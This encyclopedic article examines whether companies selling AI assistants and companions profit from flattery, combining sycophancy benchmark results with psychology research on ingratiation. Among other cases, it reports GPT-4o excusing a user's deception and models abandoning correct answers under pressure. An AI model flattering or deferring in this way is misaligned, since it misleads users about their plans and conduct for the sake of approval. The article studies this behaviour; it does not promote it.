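# Commercial incentives for flattery in AI companions and assistants

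## Flattery, sycophancy and the products concerned

Flattery is praise given to win the recipient's liking or compliance, whether or not it is accurate. Salespeople and subordinates have long used it. AI chatbots now praise their users too, and the companies that sell them earn more when people enjoy, trust and keep using the product. Whether this gives companies a reason to supply flattery is a question for psychology and economics as much as for computer science, and lawmakers have begun to consider it.

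Suppose a user asks a chatbot for feedback on a plan to start a mobile dog-grooming business. The plan lists every competitor in town with their prices, which took some work. It also assumes that half the dog owners in the county will book a wash every month, and without that assumption the business loses money.

One possible reply accurately praises the competitor research as thorough, but points out that nothing supports the booking forecast and advises the user to test demand before buying a van. Another flatters the user by calling the plan brilliant and saying they have the instincts of a born founder. A third contains no compliment, but accepts the forecast and calculates how many vans the business will need by its second year. The second and third replies both leave the bad forecast unchallenged, but only the second judges the user as a person.

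### What the terms mean

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) draws on decades of communication research into flattery between people. It describes flattery as overt and excessive praise, often strategic, that satisfies someone's vanity and benefits the flatterer. Flattery need not contain a falsehood, since a flatterer can dwell on real strengths and leave out the faults. Praise for thorough competitor research is harmless in an honest review, but it becomes flattery when it comes from a van dealer whose ulterior motive is to close a sale.

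Flattery is one form of what psychologists call ingratiation, a set of tactics for being liked that also includes agreeing with people and doing them favors. An employee who agrees with a manager's bad idea to win approval is ingratiating himself without praising the manager.

Dictionaries treat sycophancy as a kind of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) compares five dictionaries. Merriam-Webster's definition is "obsequious flattery", and others add that the sycophant is insincere, wants something and targets the powerful. The original Greek word means "one who shows the fig". In classical Athens it meant a false accuser, though nobody is sure what figs had to do with it (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026, *FIGS*).

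AI researchers use "sycophancy" more broadly, to mean an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. By that definition the reply about vans is sycophantic, although it contains no flattery. Researchers also mostly leave motive out of the definition. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, because most studies cannot observe intent, and Du and colleagues argue that an AI system has no goals of its own to advance. Any ulterior motive behind a chatbot's compliment would therefore be the company's. The company may have wanted the chatbot to compliment users, or it may have wanted only users' approval and got the compliments as a side effect.

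Often there is no fact to check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, give the example of a person who had pretended to a partner of two years to be unemployed, and who asked whether this was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o model cleared the user, on the ground that the deception seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy: sycophancy toward the user's actions and self-image. They build the idea on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the image of themselves that people want to keep up in company. A reply can protect face in several ways:

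- it can validate the user's feelings;
- it can hedge where clear advice would sting;
- it can accept a doubtful premise without comment;
- it can take the user's side in a quarrel, whichever side that happens to be.

Ordinary readers seem to distinguish flattery from agreement. Rehani and colleagues had 877 people, in three samples, read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behavior. The rating items that remained after analysis fell into three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view and never questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement about the conversation. The groups correlated weakly to moderately, so people are somewhat more likely to find a chatbot fawning if it agrees with everything, but they often see agreement without finding it fawning.

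### Why measurements of sycophancy disagree

Most research on sycophancy measures agreement with users rather than flattery. In a review of 70 papers, Ye and colleagues classified 44 as dealing with models that contradict a correct answer to match a user's error, and 12 as dealing with praise of the user's abilities, character or work. A finding about sycophancy may therefore not apply to flattery.

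One of Google's Gemini models ranked as the most sycophantic in one test, and another ranked as the least sycophantic in a second. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three models mathematical and medical questions, objected to the answers with rising insistence, and counted how often the models changed them. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed its answers most often, in 62.47% of cases. Cheng and colleagues asked eleven models for personal advice and compared the replies with people's answers to the same requests. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic. On forum posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, it validated the writer about as often as human commenters did, while GPT-4o did so 76 percentage points more often than the commenters.

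Pro and Flash are different models, so this is a reversal within a model family, not within a single model. The SycEval figure also counts a model as sycophantic whether it drops a wrong answer or a right one after an objection. Most of Gemini's changes were toward the correct answer. It had the highest overall sycophancy rate of the three models but the lowest rate of harmful changes, 9.25%.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, made a cleaner comparison by giving the same three small open models three tests. One was based on SycEval and counted only harmful changes, one checked whether the model sided with the user's stated opinions, and one came from ELEPHANT.

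| Model | Gives up a correct answer | Sides with the user's opinion | Shows social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 42.6% | 91.7% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 67.9% | 93.5% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 45.7% | 93.5% | 74.0% |

The columns use different scales. The opinion test offers two options, so random answers would side with the user half the time. OLMo 3 comes first or ties for first on every test, so the order of these models is more consistent than the Gemini case would suggest. But SmolLM3's sycophancy score is 43% or 92%, depending on the test.

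Small choices in a test's design also affect the results. In some of SycEval's objections the user only doubts the model's answer, and in others the user names a different one. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the form of the objection. They tested small open models, so the size of the effect may not hold for large commercial ones. Results also depend on the grader. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated SycEval and had two AI graders mark the same 400 answers, one flagged 93 as sycophantic and the other 40.

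Distinguishing flattery from ordinary kindness is a harder problem. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model write 50 pairs of replies to people seeking advice. Both replies in a pair opened with the same warm sentence and gave the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the evidence supported and the other simply endorsed the user. ELEPHANT's validation detector flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the endorsements, so it was detecting warmth and did not measure whether the user had earned the endorsement. ELEPHANT's published scores partly correct for this by subtracting, for most advice requests, the rate at which people validated the same users. That correction depends on who those people are, and strangers on an internet forum may be colder than a good adviser.

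*FIGS* proposes a more relevant rule: praise, criticism and blame should be in proportion to the grounds for them. Pulipaka and colleagues illustrate it with a team lead who wants to complain about a colleague's missed deadline. A chatbot could correctly point out that a missed deadline does not prove bad intent, and in the same reply call the complaint proof of exceptional leadership. A test that checks only for wrong answers would miss this unearned compliment, because the chatbot's judgment on the facts would be sound.

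Experts fairly readily recognize that kind of open flattery as sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise of the user averaged +1.74, while deference shown only in the choice of language averaged +0.21, close to neutral. Although 94% of the researchers agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, any two of them were likely to differ considerably about which behaviors are sycophantic.

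### Assistants and companions

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot sold mainly as a tool for information and tasks. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are familiar examples. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or marketed for an ongoing emotional or social relationship. Replika and Character.ai are examples, and each has millions of active users.

People also turn to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for therapy and social support, as Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They define a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, so someone who confides in ChatGPT every evening has a companion. Their definition is useful for studying what happens to users, though the narrower one is better suited to studying what companies sell. Companies also blur the distinction, as Elon Musk's xAI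 did by putting flirtatious companion characters in the app for Grok, its general assistant. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, that 52% of US teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month in 2025.

The same model can be more sycophantic when the subject is personal. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4, validated the user more strongly in replies about conflicts in private life than in replies about conflicts at work. In longer conversations, Pulipaka and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were most frequent on family and friends and least frequent on science and technology. Someone who confides in an assistant may therefore meet more sycophancy than someone who uses the same product to check code.

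### How the products earn money

A chatbot company can collect money from users, from those who want to sell them something, or from organizations that buy the product. Users pay through subscriptions, usually a monthly fee for a more capable or less restricted version. They may also make in-app purchases of extras, such as a virtual gift or a new outfit for a companion character. Advertisers pay to appear beside the conversation. Under a shopping commission, a merchant pays the chatbot company a share of a sale that began in the chat. Business contracts cover firms that buy access for their staff and developers who build the model into their own software and pay by usage.

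A single company can have several sources of revenue. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), an announcement from August 31, lists advertising as part of the business, alongside consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings and usage-based access for developers. Advertising helps pay for a free tier of ChatGPT. Across all its versions, ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

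Advertising is the newest of these revenue sources. OpenAI launched ChatGPT ads in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The number of advertisers has since risen from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000, and ads are available in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the annual rate at $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Annual rates like this scale up recent income to twelve months, and Friar gave hers just after the Cyber Monday sales. She said the rate before the holiday season was $2 billion.

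These sources of income may not all reward praise, since a subscriber may like compliments from the same software that an employer pays for to get correct work. The question is when a company gains by having its product praise users more than they deserve.

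## Why insincere praise still raises liking

Excessive praise benefits a company only if it works on customers, most of whom know the company wants their money. Psychologists were studying flattery by salespeople and ambitious employees decades before AI companions went on sale. Their experiments give good evidence that praise makes people like whoever gives it, and one set suggests that some of this liking lasts even when people see through the praise. It is far less certain whether they then spend more.

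### The wish to believe praise

Most people want to think well of themselves, which psychologists call the self-enhancement motive, and praise helps them do it. Suppose a van dealer tells a customer, "You have the instincts of a born founder." The customer feels pleased immediately, but to discount the compliment he has to ask himself what the dealer wants. He has little reason to ask, because the answer would spoil the pleasure.

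Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* describes how flattery can be comfortable for both people. The target is often unaware of it, and the flatterer may be too, since much ingratiation is unconscious. The flatterer may think that the two of them simply get along. Edward Jones, whose 1964 book on ingratiation was influential, called this an "autistic conspiracy", using "autistic" in an older sense of thinking ruled by wishes. Both people get what they want, so neither has much reason to look closely at the exchange.

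Researchers can study the motive to believe flattery by comparing people who receive a compliment with people who watch someone else receive it. Both hear the same words from a flatterer with the same possible motive, but only the recipient has a flattering belief to gain. Vonk, the psychologist who wrote *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), reports that observers quickly notice ingratiation, while its targets are less suspicious and tend to like the ingratiator. In *The slime effect* (1998), she found that observers intensely dislike someone who charms superiors and is unpleasant to subordinates.

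This comparison does not quite isolate vanity, because recipients also know things that observers don't. Someone who spent a week researching competitors has good reason to accept praise for thoroughness, because they know about work that a bystander didn't see. People also tend to rate themselves above average at most things, so they may find a compliment believable as well as pleasant.

If praise works because people believe it, it should work less well than usual on a person who has just been thinking about his own faults, but if it works because people want to hear it, it should work better. Two marketing researchers later ran a version of this test, and the results favored the second explanation.

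### How large the effect is

Gordon (1996) combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of a person's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much people liked that person. A manager may therefore like an employee who flatters them without thinking much better of the employee's work. This difference could also matter for chatbots, since being likeable is most of what a companion offers, while someone who pays for an assistant to check code also cares how well it does the job.

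A single sentence of praise can raise liking. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti asked 63 Italian university students to imagine a campaign for student representative and read about 250 words of a candidate's speech. In one version, the candidate added that he expected many good ideas from his audience because he had always valued the students of their department. The students then rated him on qualities such as skill, sincerity and reliability, and said whether they would vote for him. Those who read the compliment to their own department rated him higher than those who read the speech without it.

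Cavazza and Guidetti also examined why the flattery worked. Flattered students did not write down more thoughts about the speech, or more favorable ones, so the compliment does not seem to have worked by making them think harder about the candidate's case. They also did not find him more manipulative or hypocritical. The researchers concluded that the students liked him in return for his liking them. For a second experiment, they recruited 175 students and used a candidate for political office, who addressed either students or farmers. Flattery raised his ratings again, although the researchers dropped 41 participants who could not remember which group he was addressing.

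In the first experiment, suspicion was fairly low whether or not students received a compliment. They may have had no reason to discount a compliment from a fellow student, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the motive is obvious.

The effect seems to be weaker in real workplaces, where people have more chance to notice a motive. A later meta-analysis by Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) found that ingratiation had a correlation of 0.33 with ratings and other work outcomes in laboratory studies, and 0.21 in field studies. These correlations correspond to about 11% of the variation in outcomes in the laboratory and about 4% in the field.

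The contrast may be even sharper in Gordon's data. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum post that summarizes both meta-analyses, puts the average effect of ingratiation in field studies below zero. A reply in the discussion pointed to Gordon's tables, where the setting no longer predicted the effect once the analysis controlled for how obvious the ingratiation was. Close colleagues may be better than strangers in a laboratory at noticing that someone has turned charming. This is a second-hand reading of the tables, but it fits Gordon's finding that the effect depends on how transparent the ingratiation seems.

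A rating is a considered judgment, and a person may rate a flatterer lower yet still feel warmer toward him than before. Flattering customers may therefore still benefit a company, even when its interest in pleasing them is obvious.

### Praise from a store that wants a sale

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, marketing researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, looked for that warmer feeling in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). Participants read a leaflet for a new department store that praised their impeccable sense of style and eye for high fashion, though it was written by people who had never met them and plainly wanted to sell them clothes. Participants overwhelmingly classed the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*.

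The experiments draw on dual attitudes theory, which holds that a person can have two attitudes toward the same thing at once, an implicit one that is fast and automatic and an explicit one that the person reports after time to reflect.

On the dual view, a person can hold two attitudes toward the same thing at once. The van dealer's customer is pleased by the compliment, then notices the dealer's motive and revises his opinion. He keeps the favorable opinion too, and it can still influence him when he is no longer thinking about the motive. On a simpler view, people have only one attitude at a time, so the revised opinion replaces the favorable one.

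#### Answers in five seconds

Chan and Sengupta used a time limit to separate the two attitudes. They gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, and gave the others unlimited time. Correcting a first impression takes thought, so hurried answers should reflect the uncorrected reaction. The hurried group rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more positively, according to HKUST Business School's summary of the research.

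The sincerity result makes the experiment harder to interpret. If the hurried participants thought the store fairly sincere, some may not yet have realized that it was flattering them. The experiment would then show that people are pleased before they see through flattery, which is less surprising than staying pleased afterward. It also compared different people, so it could not show that the same person held both attitudes. The claim that the two attitudes coexist depends more on the other experiments.

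#### A choice three days later

The best evidence for a lasting effect comes from an experiment in which participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. After a similar exercise with the leaflet, some participants chose immediately and the rest came back three days later to choose. Chan and Sengupta reasoned that by then the considered opinion would be harder to recall and the automatic one would have more influence. Among those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later.

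Everyone in this comparison had read the flattering leaflet, so the 54% and 80% figures show the difference between immediate and delayed choices, not between unflattered and flattered customers. If the flattering store and the store without flattery were otherwise equally attractive, about half the participants would have picked each coupon by chance. Relative to that benchmark, flattery made almost no difference at first and a large one three days later.

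The rise of 26 percentage points is hard to explain if people had permanently revised their opinion of the store, but it does not prove that they held two attitudes all along. They might have had one attitude and partly forgotten why they had judged the store less favorably, while still remembering something pleasant about it. The distinction would matter little to a company, because under both accounts the customer's skepticism fades faster than the goodwill.

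#### Intentions to buy

Another of the studies followed 55 students, who gave both instant and considered responses to the leaflet. Three days later, the researchers asked them again about their attitudes to the store and whether they intended to buy from it, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, an article in a university magazine. The students' implicit attitudes better predicted how likely they said they were to buy from the store and join its club.

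This finding comes from comparing people who had all been flattered. Those whose quick reactions to the store were more favorable were more likely to say they would shop there. The comparison helps identify which attitude matters, but it doesn't show how many more people intended to shop there because of the flattery.

The sample is also small for comparing predictors. If half the students had given timed answers and half untimed ones, an observed correlation of 0.4 in a group of 27 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.7. The two groups' correlations would have to differ greatly for anyone to be confident that one attitude predicted intentions better than the other.

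#### Bad news about the store

Chan and Sengupta next tested whether the favorable reaction would last after participants read about the store's drawbacks, such as high prices and a limited range of clothes. Participants' explicit attitudes became less favorable, but the implicit attitudes that the flattery had created did not.

Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) had found a similar pattern in research that did not involve flattery. People formed new automatic preferences easily but had trouble reversing them, while the preferences they reported changed more readily. The time limit suggests another possible reason for the flattery result. A participant with five seconds to answer may not have had time to recall the high prices. His quick answer could stay favorable even if the prices would influence him in a shop, where he could take his time and look at the price tags.

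#### Who needs the compliment

Chan and Sengupta also changed how much people wanted praise. They asked some participants to write about a trait they valued in themselves before seeing the leaflet, an exercise psychologists call self-affirmation. These participants then had less favorable implicit attitudes than people who had not done the exercise. Other participants wrote about an aspect of their personality they wanted to change, and flattery then had a stronger effect on their implicit attitudes.

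These results are the clearest support for the self-enhancement explanation. The compliment had less effect after people thought about a good trait of theirs. If they accepted it because it matched a high opinion of themselves, thinking about a good trait should have made it more convincing. The trait and the compliment don't match exactly, since a person can dislike his impatience and still think he dresses well. But wanting reassurance explains both results more easily than finding the praise believable does.

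They also suggest that people who have just been dwelling on a personal failing are likely to respond more to flattery than people who already feel good about themselves. People often take their failings to a friend, and now to a chatbot, so many users of a product that offers emotional support will come to it at such moments.

### From liking to buying

The experiments used a leaflet, and nobody could buy anything, but accounts of this research for managers often present it as a finding about sales. The HKUST magazine article says that flattered people were more likely to "actually purchase" from the store, though the same article describes the store as fictional. HKUST Business School's *Research resonates* (2013) goes further and describes customers who return and buy after an in-store salesperson shamelessly flatters them.

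Sales advice based on the study has the same problem. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* recommends complimenting customers in conversations and promotional material, even customers the seller hardly knows. In *In an Age of Authenticity, Does Insincere Flattery Fit?*, Jackson tells real-estate agents that flattered customers are more likely to buy. But a clothing leaflet is weak evidence about selling houses, because buyers spend weeks comparing prices and surveys, which gives their explicit attitudes plenty of time to affect the decision.

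What Chan and Sengupta measured falls into three kinds, which come progressively closer to a sale:

- **Liking:** participants rated the leaflet and the store, and hurried ratings were more favorable than considered ones.
- **Intention:** participants estimated how likely they were to buy or to join the store's club, and implicit attitudes were the better predictor of those estimates.
- **Choice:** participants picked one of two coupons, and more of them picked the flattering store's after a delay.

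None of the experiments measured actual buying. The coupon choice comes closest. Participants had to give up one coupon to get the other, so their choice reveals more than a rating would. But choosing cost them no money, and someone might take a coupon and never use it, or use it once and decide that the clothes are too expensive.

Stated intentions are a poor substitute for sales figures, because people often don't do what they say they will. *Words-Deeds Gap for the Purchase of Fairtrade Products* reviews research on shoppers who say they favor fair-trade goods but do not buy accordingly. One proposed explanation is that people have dual attitudes, reporting an explicit attitude that makes them look good while an implicit one guides what they buy. Only one paper in the review explicitly used this theory. In it, Govind and colleagues found evidence of dual attitudes in two longitudinal studies.

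That explanation partly supports Chan and Sengupta's general idea, since it also implies that stated opinions are a bad guide to behavior. But it is also a reason to doubt stated intentions as evidence that flattery sells. If shoppers' reports about fair-trade coffee are unreliable, their reports about a store they have never visited are unreliable too.

Chan and Sengupta's coupon experiment makes it plausible that obvious flattery could increase purchases, and it shows that a customer's skepticism at the time is not enough to rule this out. It does not estimate how many extra sales a company should expect. A more direct test would randomly assign customers to receive either a flattering message or an equally friendly one without flattery, check that those who were flattered recognized it, and record what each group spent over several months.

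Outside these experiments, Cavazza and Guidetti cite studies in which customers found a salesperson who complimented them more trustworthy and were more willing to comply. They also cite studies in which suspicion of the salesperson's motive weakened or reversed the effect. What makes customers suspect a motive therefore matters to the commercial case for flattery, even if some goodwill remains once they do.

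### How secure the finding is

The largest dispute is over what a quick answer measures. *Extending the Implicit Association Test (IAT)* points out that researchers use "implicit" both for a kind of test and for a kind of attitude in memory. An implicit test need not measure an implicit attitude. A participant with a five-second limit still knows that the question is about the store and still chooses an answer, so the answer may be hasty without coming from an unconscious attitude. Summaries of the study that describe flattery as working outside people's awareness are stating the theory, which the time limit alone cannot confirm.

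Hurried people might also give higher ratings for a more ordinary reason, such as habitual politeness when they have no time to think. Two results make this less likely. Self-affirmation lowered implicit evaluations of a store that had sent the same kind of flattery, which a general habit of politeness would not explain. In later experiments by the same researchers, people who watched a salesperson flatter another customer reacted negatively when they had very little time to answer (HKUST Business School, 2016), so time pressure does not make every answer more positive.

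Other research is mixed on whether implicit attitudes guide behavior. Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, studied a test that infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. The test results did not correlate with the attitudes people reported. In the study that also measured behavior, only the reported attitudes predicted what people did. Chan and Sengupta, however, found that implicit attitudes predicted stated intentions to buy better than reported attitudes did.

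The two studies used different measures, so one does not refute the other. Timed answers about a store may have predicted intentions better because they are much closer to ordinary opinions than sorting speeds are. *What moderates implicit–explicit consistency?* (Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues) describes implicit and explicit measures as positively related overall, but to varying degrees. Gut reactions may not always outweigh considered opinions, and they probably matter more in choosing between two similar coupons than in deciding whether to keep paying for an expensive subscription.

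The choice of participants and product also limits the finding. At least some of the experiments used students, who may care more than most people about looking stylish. The praise concerned fashion sense, which readers can easily believe they have and which is harder to check than accounting skill. The research also comes from one university in Hong Kong, and attitudes to compliments differ between cultures. Wang, Sagara and Kahle (2016) note in *You Look Marvelous* that only a few studies have compared how consumers in different countries respond to ingratiation.

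Cavazza and Guidetti, working in a different country and studying politicians instead of shops, also found that impersonal praise for a whole group raised liking. This gives a little support to the first half of Chan and Sengupta's argument, that flattery produces a favorable reaction even when the flatterer does not know the person he is praising. The Italian experiments did not test the second half, that the reaction persists even when people's considered judgment goes against the flatterer, because the students gave only considered ratings and were not very suspicious to begin with.

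The leaflet was also a single message that readers could put down and forget, whereas a person who uses a chatbot every day may receive hundreds of compliments from it. Repetition could build up goodwill, or it could remind him of the company's motive so often that he never goes the three days without a reminder that would let his skepticism fade. The self-affirmation result suggests another possibility. A user who has already heard several times in an evening that he is perceptive may feel good enough about himself that the next compliment has little effect.

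## How people recognize persuasion and discount it

A customer can discount a compliment only if it occurs to him that the flatterer wants something. Nearly everyone knows that salespeople flatter, but people don't always think of this while one is flattering them. Consumer researchers have studied what people know about persuasion, when they use that knowledge, and how they then respond.

### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

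Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that most theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. In their model, a persuader and a target each have goals, and the target draws on three kinds of knowledge. A van dealer's customer has topic knowledge about vans, such as what they cost and how long they last. He has agent knowledge about this dealer, who may work on commission. He also has persuasion knowledge, his beliefs about how people in general persuade others. For example, he may have noticed that salespeople tend to compliment customers shortly before naming a price.

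According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about what marketers want, how their tactics affect the mind, and whether those tactics are effective and appropriate. People can switch between the roles of persuader and target, so someone who has sold things may recognize a tactic when they are the customer.

The turning point in the model is what Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning. The dealer says the customer has the instincts of a born founder, and the customer takes this as an opinion about his business plan. Then he hears the dealer say the same thing to the next person in the showroom, and he now regards the remark as a sales tactic. He may also wonder whether the free coffee and the friendly questions about his dogs were tactics too.

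His response is called coping, and it need not mean resistance. He could walk out, or ignore the compliment and check the mileage. He could conclude that the dealer badly wants a sale and ask for a lower price. He could even enjoy the compliment and buy the van he had already chosen.

Recognizing persuasion can also make a seller more believable. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which using persuasion knowledge could lead people to find a message more credible. People trust some of the tactics they recognize. If a dealer hands over an independent inspection report, the customer can reasonably give it weight even though he sees that it is meant to persuade him. Isaac and Grayson argue in *Priming skepticism* that many experiments bias participants toward skepticism by prompting them with material about the suspicious side of marketing. Research on persuasion may therefore exaggerate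 how wary people are. This criticism probably matters less for flattery, since few people would count it among the tactics they trust.

### When suspicion comes to mind

In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) proposed that people use persuasion knowledge when they infer that a salesperson may have an ulterior motive. They expected this to depend on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity the customer has to spare.

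Campbell and Kirmani studied reactions to a salesperson who flattered a customer either before a purchase, when the motive is easy to see, or after it, when the motive is less obvious. They compared the judgments of targets, who were busy with the sale, and observers, who had attention to spare. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, flattery before the purchase made both groups suspicious, and they thought the salesperson less sincere. When the flattery came afterward, targets were less suspicious than observers and thought the salesperson more sincere.

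Campbell and Kirmani explain this with a theory that people judge others in two steps. They first form an impression automatically, such as that the salesperson seems nice. Correcting that impression for a possible motive takes effort, and a customer who is comparing prices and answering questions may have little to spare. The suspicious thoughts participants reported statistically accounted for the differences in how sincere they found the salesperson.

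This suggests another reason why people who receive flattery are less suspicious than people who watch it. Vonk's explanation was that recipients want to believe the compliment, while Campbell and Kirmani's is that they are busy. Comparing recipients with observers can't distinguish these explanations, because recipients are usually both busier and more flattered.

Another of their results supports the explanation that targets were less suspicious because they were busy, rather than because they wanted to believe the compliment. When the researchers first reminded busy targets of persuasion motives outside the context of the sale, the targets became more suspicious. Such a reminder should have had less effect on people determined to believe the compliment. Thinking about persuaders' motives made people suspicious, but thinking about their tactics did not. A customer may know that flattery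 is an old sales tactic and still believe the dealer's compliment until he remembers that the dealer earns a commission.

### Distrust that outlasts the sale

In Campbell and Kirmani's study, busy targets gave the salesperson some credit for a compliment that came after the purchase. In *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007), Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke found that real shoppers gave no credit for such a compliment.

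*Christmas Clerks Beware* (Lorraine Chan, 2006) describes a study of 102 students who bought sunglasses at a kiosk in the University of British Columbia's student union building. The clerk told some of them before they paid that the sunglasses were great, looked good on them and really suited them. Others heard the same three compliments after paying, and the rest got only small talk. The students filled in a questionnaire about whether and when the clerk had flattered them, and how trustworthy the clerk was. Flattery lowered their trust in the clerk even when it came after they had paid.

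The researchers call this a sinister attribution error, meaning that people suspect a bad motive without good reason. Darke told Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, that a negative reaction to apparent manipulation has become the consumer's "default position".

In her doctoral thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main (2004) found that shoppers in a real store were even less likely than people reading a scenario to distinguish between flattery before and after a purchase. In another field experiment, she tested whether a little criticism would make praise more believable. Customers who heard a negative evaluation first responded only slightly more positively to the flattery that followed.

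It is debatable whether the shoppers were making an error. A clerk who compliments a customer after the sale may want to prevent a return or bring the customer back next month. In *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings*, Main, Guo and White (2019) asked people to imagine buying sunglasses and hearing flattery before or after the purchase. In one experiment, 161 students rated whether the clerk had tried to influence their purchase. Those flattered beforehand gave an average of 5.59 out of 7, and those flattered afterward gave 4.13, slightly above the middle of the scale. In another experiment, 756 people rated whether the clerk's main goal was to make a sale, and the averages were 5.56 for flattery before the purchase and 5.22 for flattery after it. Most participants evidently thought that even a compliment after the purchase had a motive, so their distrust was at least consistent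 with what they believed.

Main and colleagues also found that the timing of flattery affected people who had worked in sales. In the larger experiment, these participants were more willing to deal with the clerk again if the flattery came after the purchase (5.25 out of 7) than before it (4.68). People with no sales experience averaged almost the same in both cases (4.49 and 4.43). But they too responded to the timing when a poster in the imagined store asked customers to see things from an employee's point of view.

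The evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than it looks. Without the poster, the effect of timing was about half a point larger among people with sales experience, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about the same size. The smaller experiment found the same pattern, though. Every customer in both experiments received flattery, so the experiments can't show whether a compliment after the purchase was better or worse than none.

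The distrust may also be specific to salespeople. Chan cites a 2003 survey in which 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 33% for auto mechanics. People might discount the same compliment less if it came from a person or an AI they did not think of as a seller.

### What onlookers think

Vonk found that observers notice ingratiation quickly. They don't always consciously object to it, however. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who saw someone else receive a compliment that seemed sincere. The onlookers' immediate reaction was negative, because they compared themselves with the recipient and felt envious, but given time to reflect, they could think well of the flatterer. This pattern is the opposite of that among readers of the store leaflet, whose immediate reaction was the warmer one.

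The envy was stronger when the flattered person was a fellow student, according to *The price of envy* (2013), a press release about the research. Envious onlookers tended to pick an expensive, stylish pair of jeans over a cheaper standard pair. Over time, their hostility toward the salesperson stopped influencing the decision, and their wish to look stylish guided it instead. Chan and Sengupta (2017) therefore suggest that stores make sure other shoppers overhear the praise.

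These results are harder to reconcile with the others because the salesperson gave the flattery after a purchase, which the researchers chose to make it seem sincere, as HKUST Business School explains. Campbell and Kirmani's observers were fairly suspicious of flattery at that point, and so were the shoppers at the sunglasses kiosk. Some onlookers may therefore have disliked the salesperson because they doubted the compliment, and not only out of envy. But suspicion alone would not explain why the reaction was stronger when the flattered person was a peer, or why it led people to choose stylish jeans.

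Onlookers also judge the person who receives the flattery. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports 13 studies with 4,612 people on leaders who do favors for flatterers. In one, 181 academics read about a doctoral student who flattered a senior professor and asked for help getting a job. They rated a professor who agreed as more naive than one who refused (2.44 against 1.91 on a seven-point scale) and as less competent, though much warmer. A leader who did a favor for a nephew also seemed less competent, but no more naive than one who refused, presumably because people thought the leader knew what he was doing.

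In a laboratory experiment, participants competing for a $10 bonus saw messages in which a rival flattered the experimenter and asked for tips. Participants were less willing to sign up for another study with that experimenter if the experimenter gave the tips (4.98 out of 7) than if the experimenter refused (5.83).

These comparisons are between leaders who rewarded flattery and leaders who didn't, so they don't show that merely receiving a compliment harms anyone's reputation. People who were not leaders also looked more naive when they rewarded a flatterer, but they did not look less competent. Someone who tells friends that a chatbot called his business plan brilliant may not hurt his reputation much, but he is more likely to look foolish if he has acted on the praise, for example by buying a van for the business.

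### Fitting the results together

The experiments seem to disagree about whether flattery works, but they asked different people different questions at different times.

| Situation | Who judged | How and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet from a store | The person flattered | Rating within five seconds | Warmer than unhurried ratings |
| Leaflet from a store | The person flattered | Choice of coupon three days later | More chose the flattering store than among those who chose at once |
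| Clerk at a sunglasses kiosk | The person flattered | Questionnaire just after buying | Less trust than after small talk |
| Flattery of another shopper | An onlooker | Quick reaction | Negative, even when the praise seemed sincere |
| Favor for a flatterer | An onlooker | Considered rating of the leader | More naive than a leader who refused |

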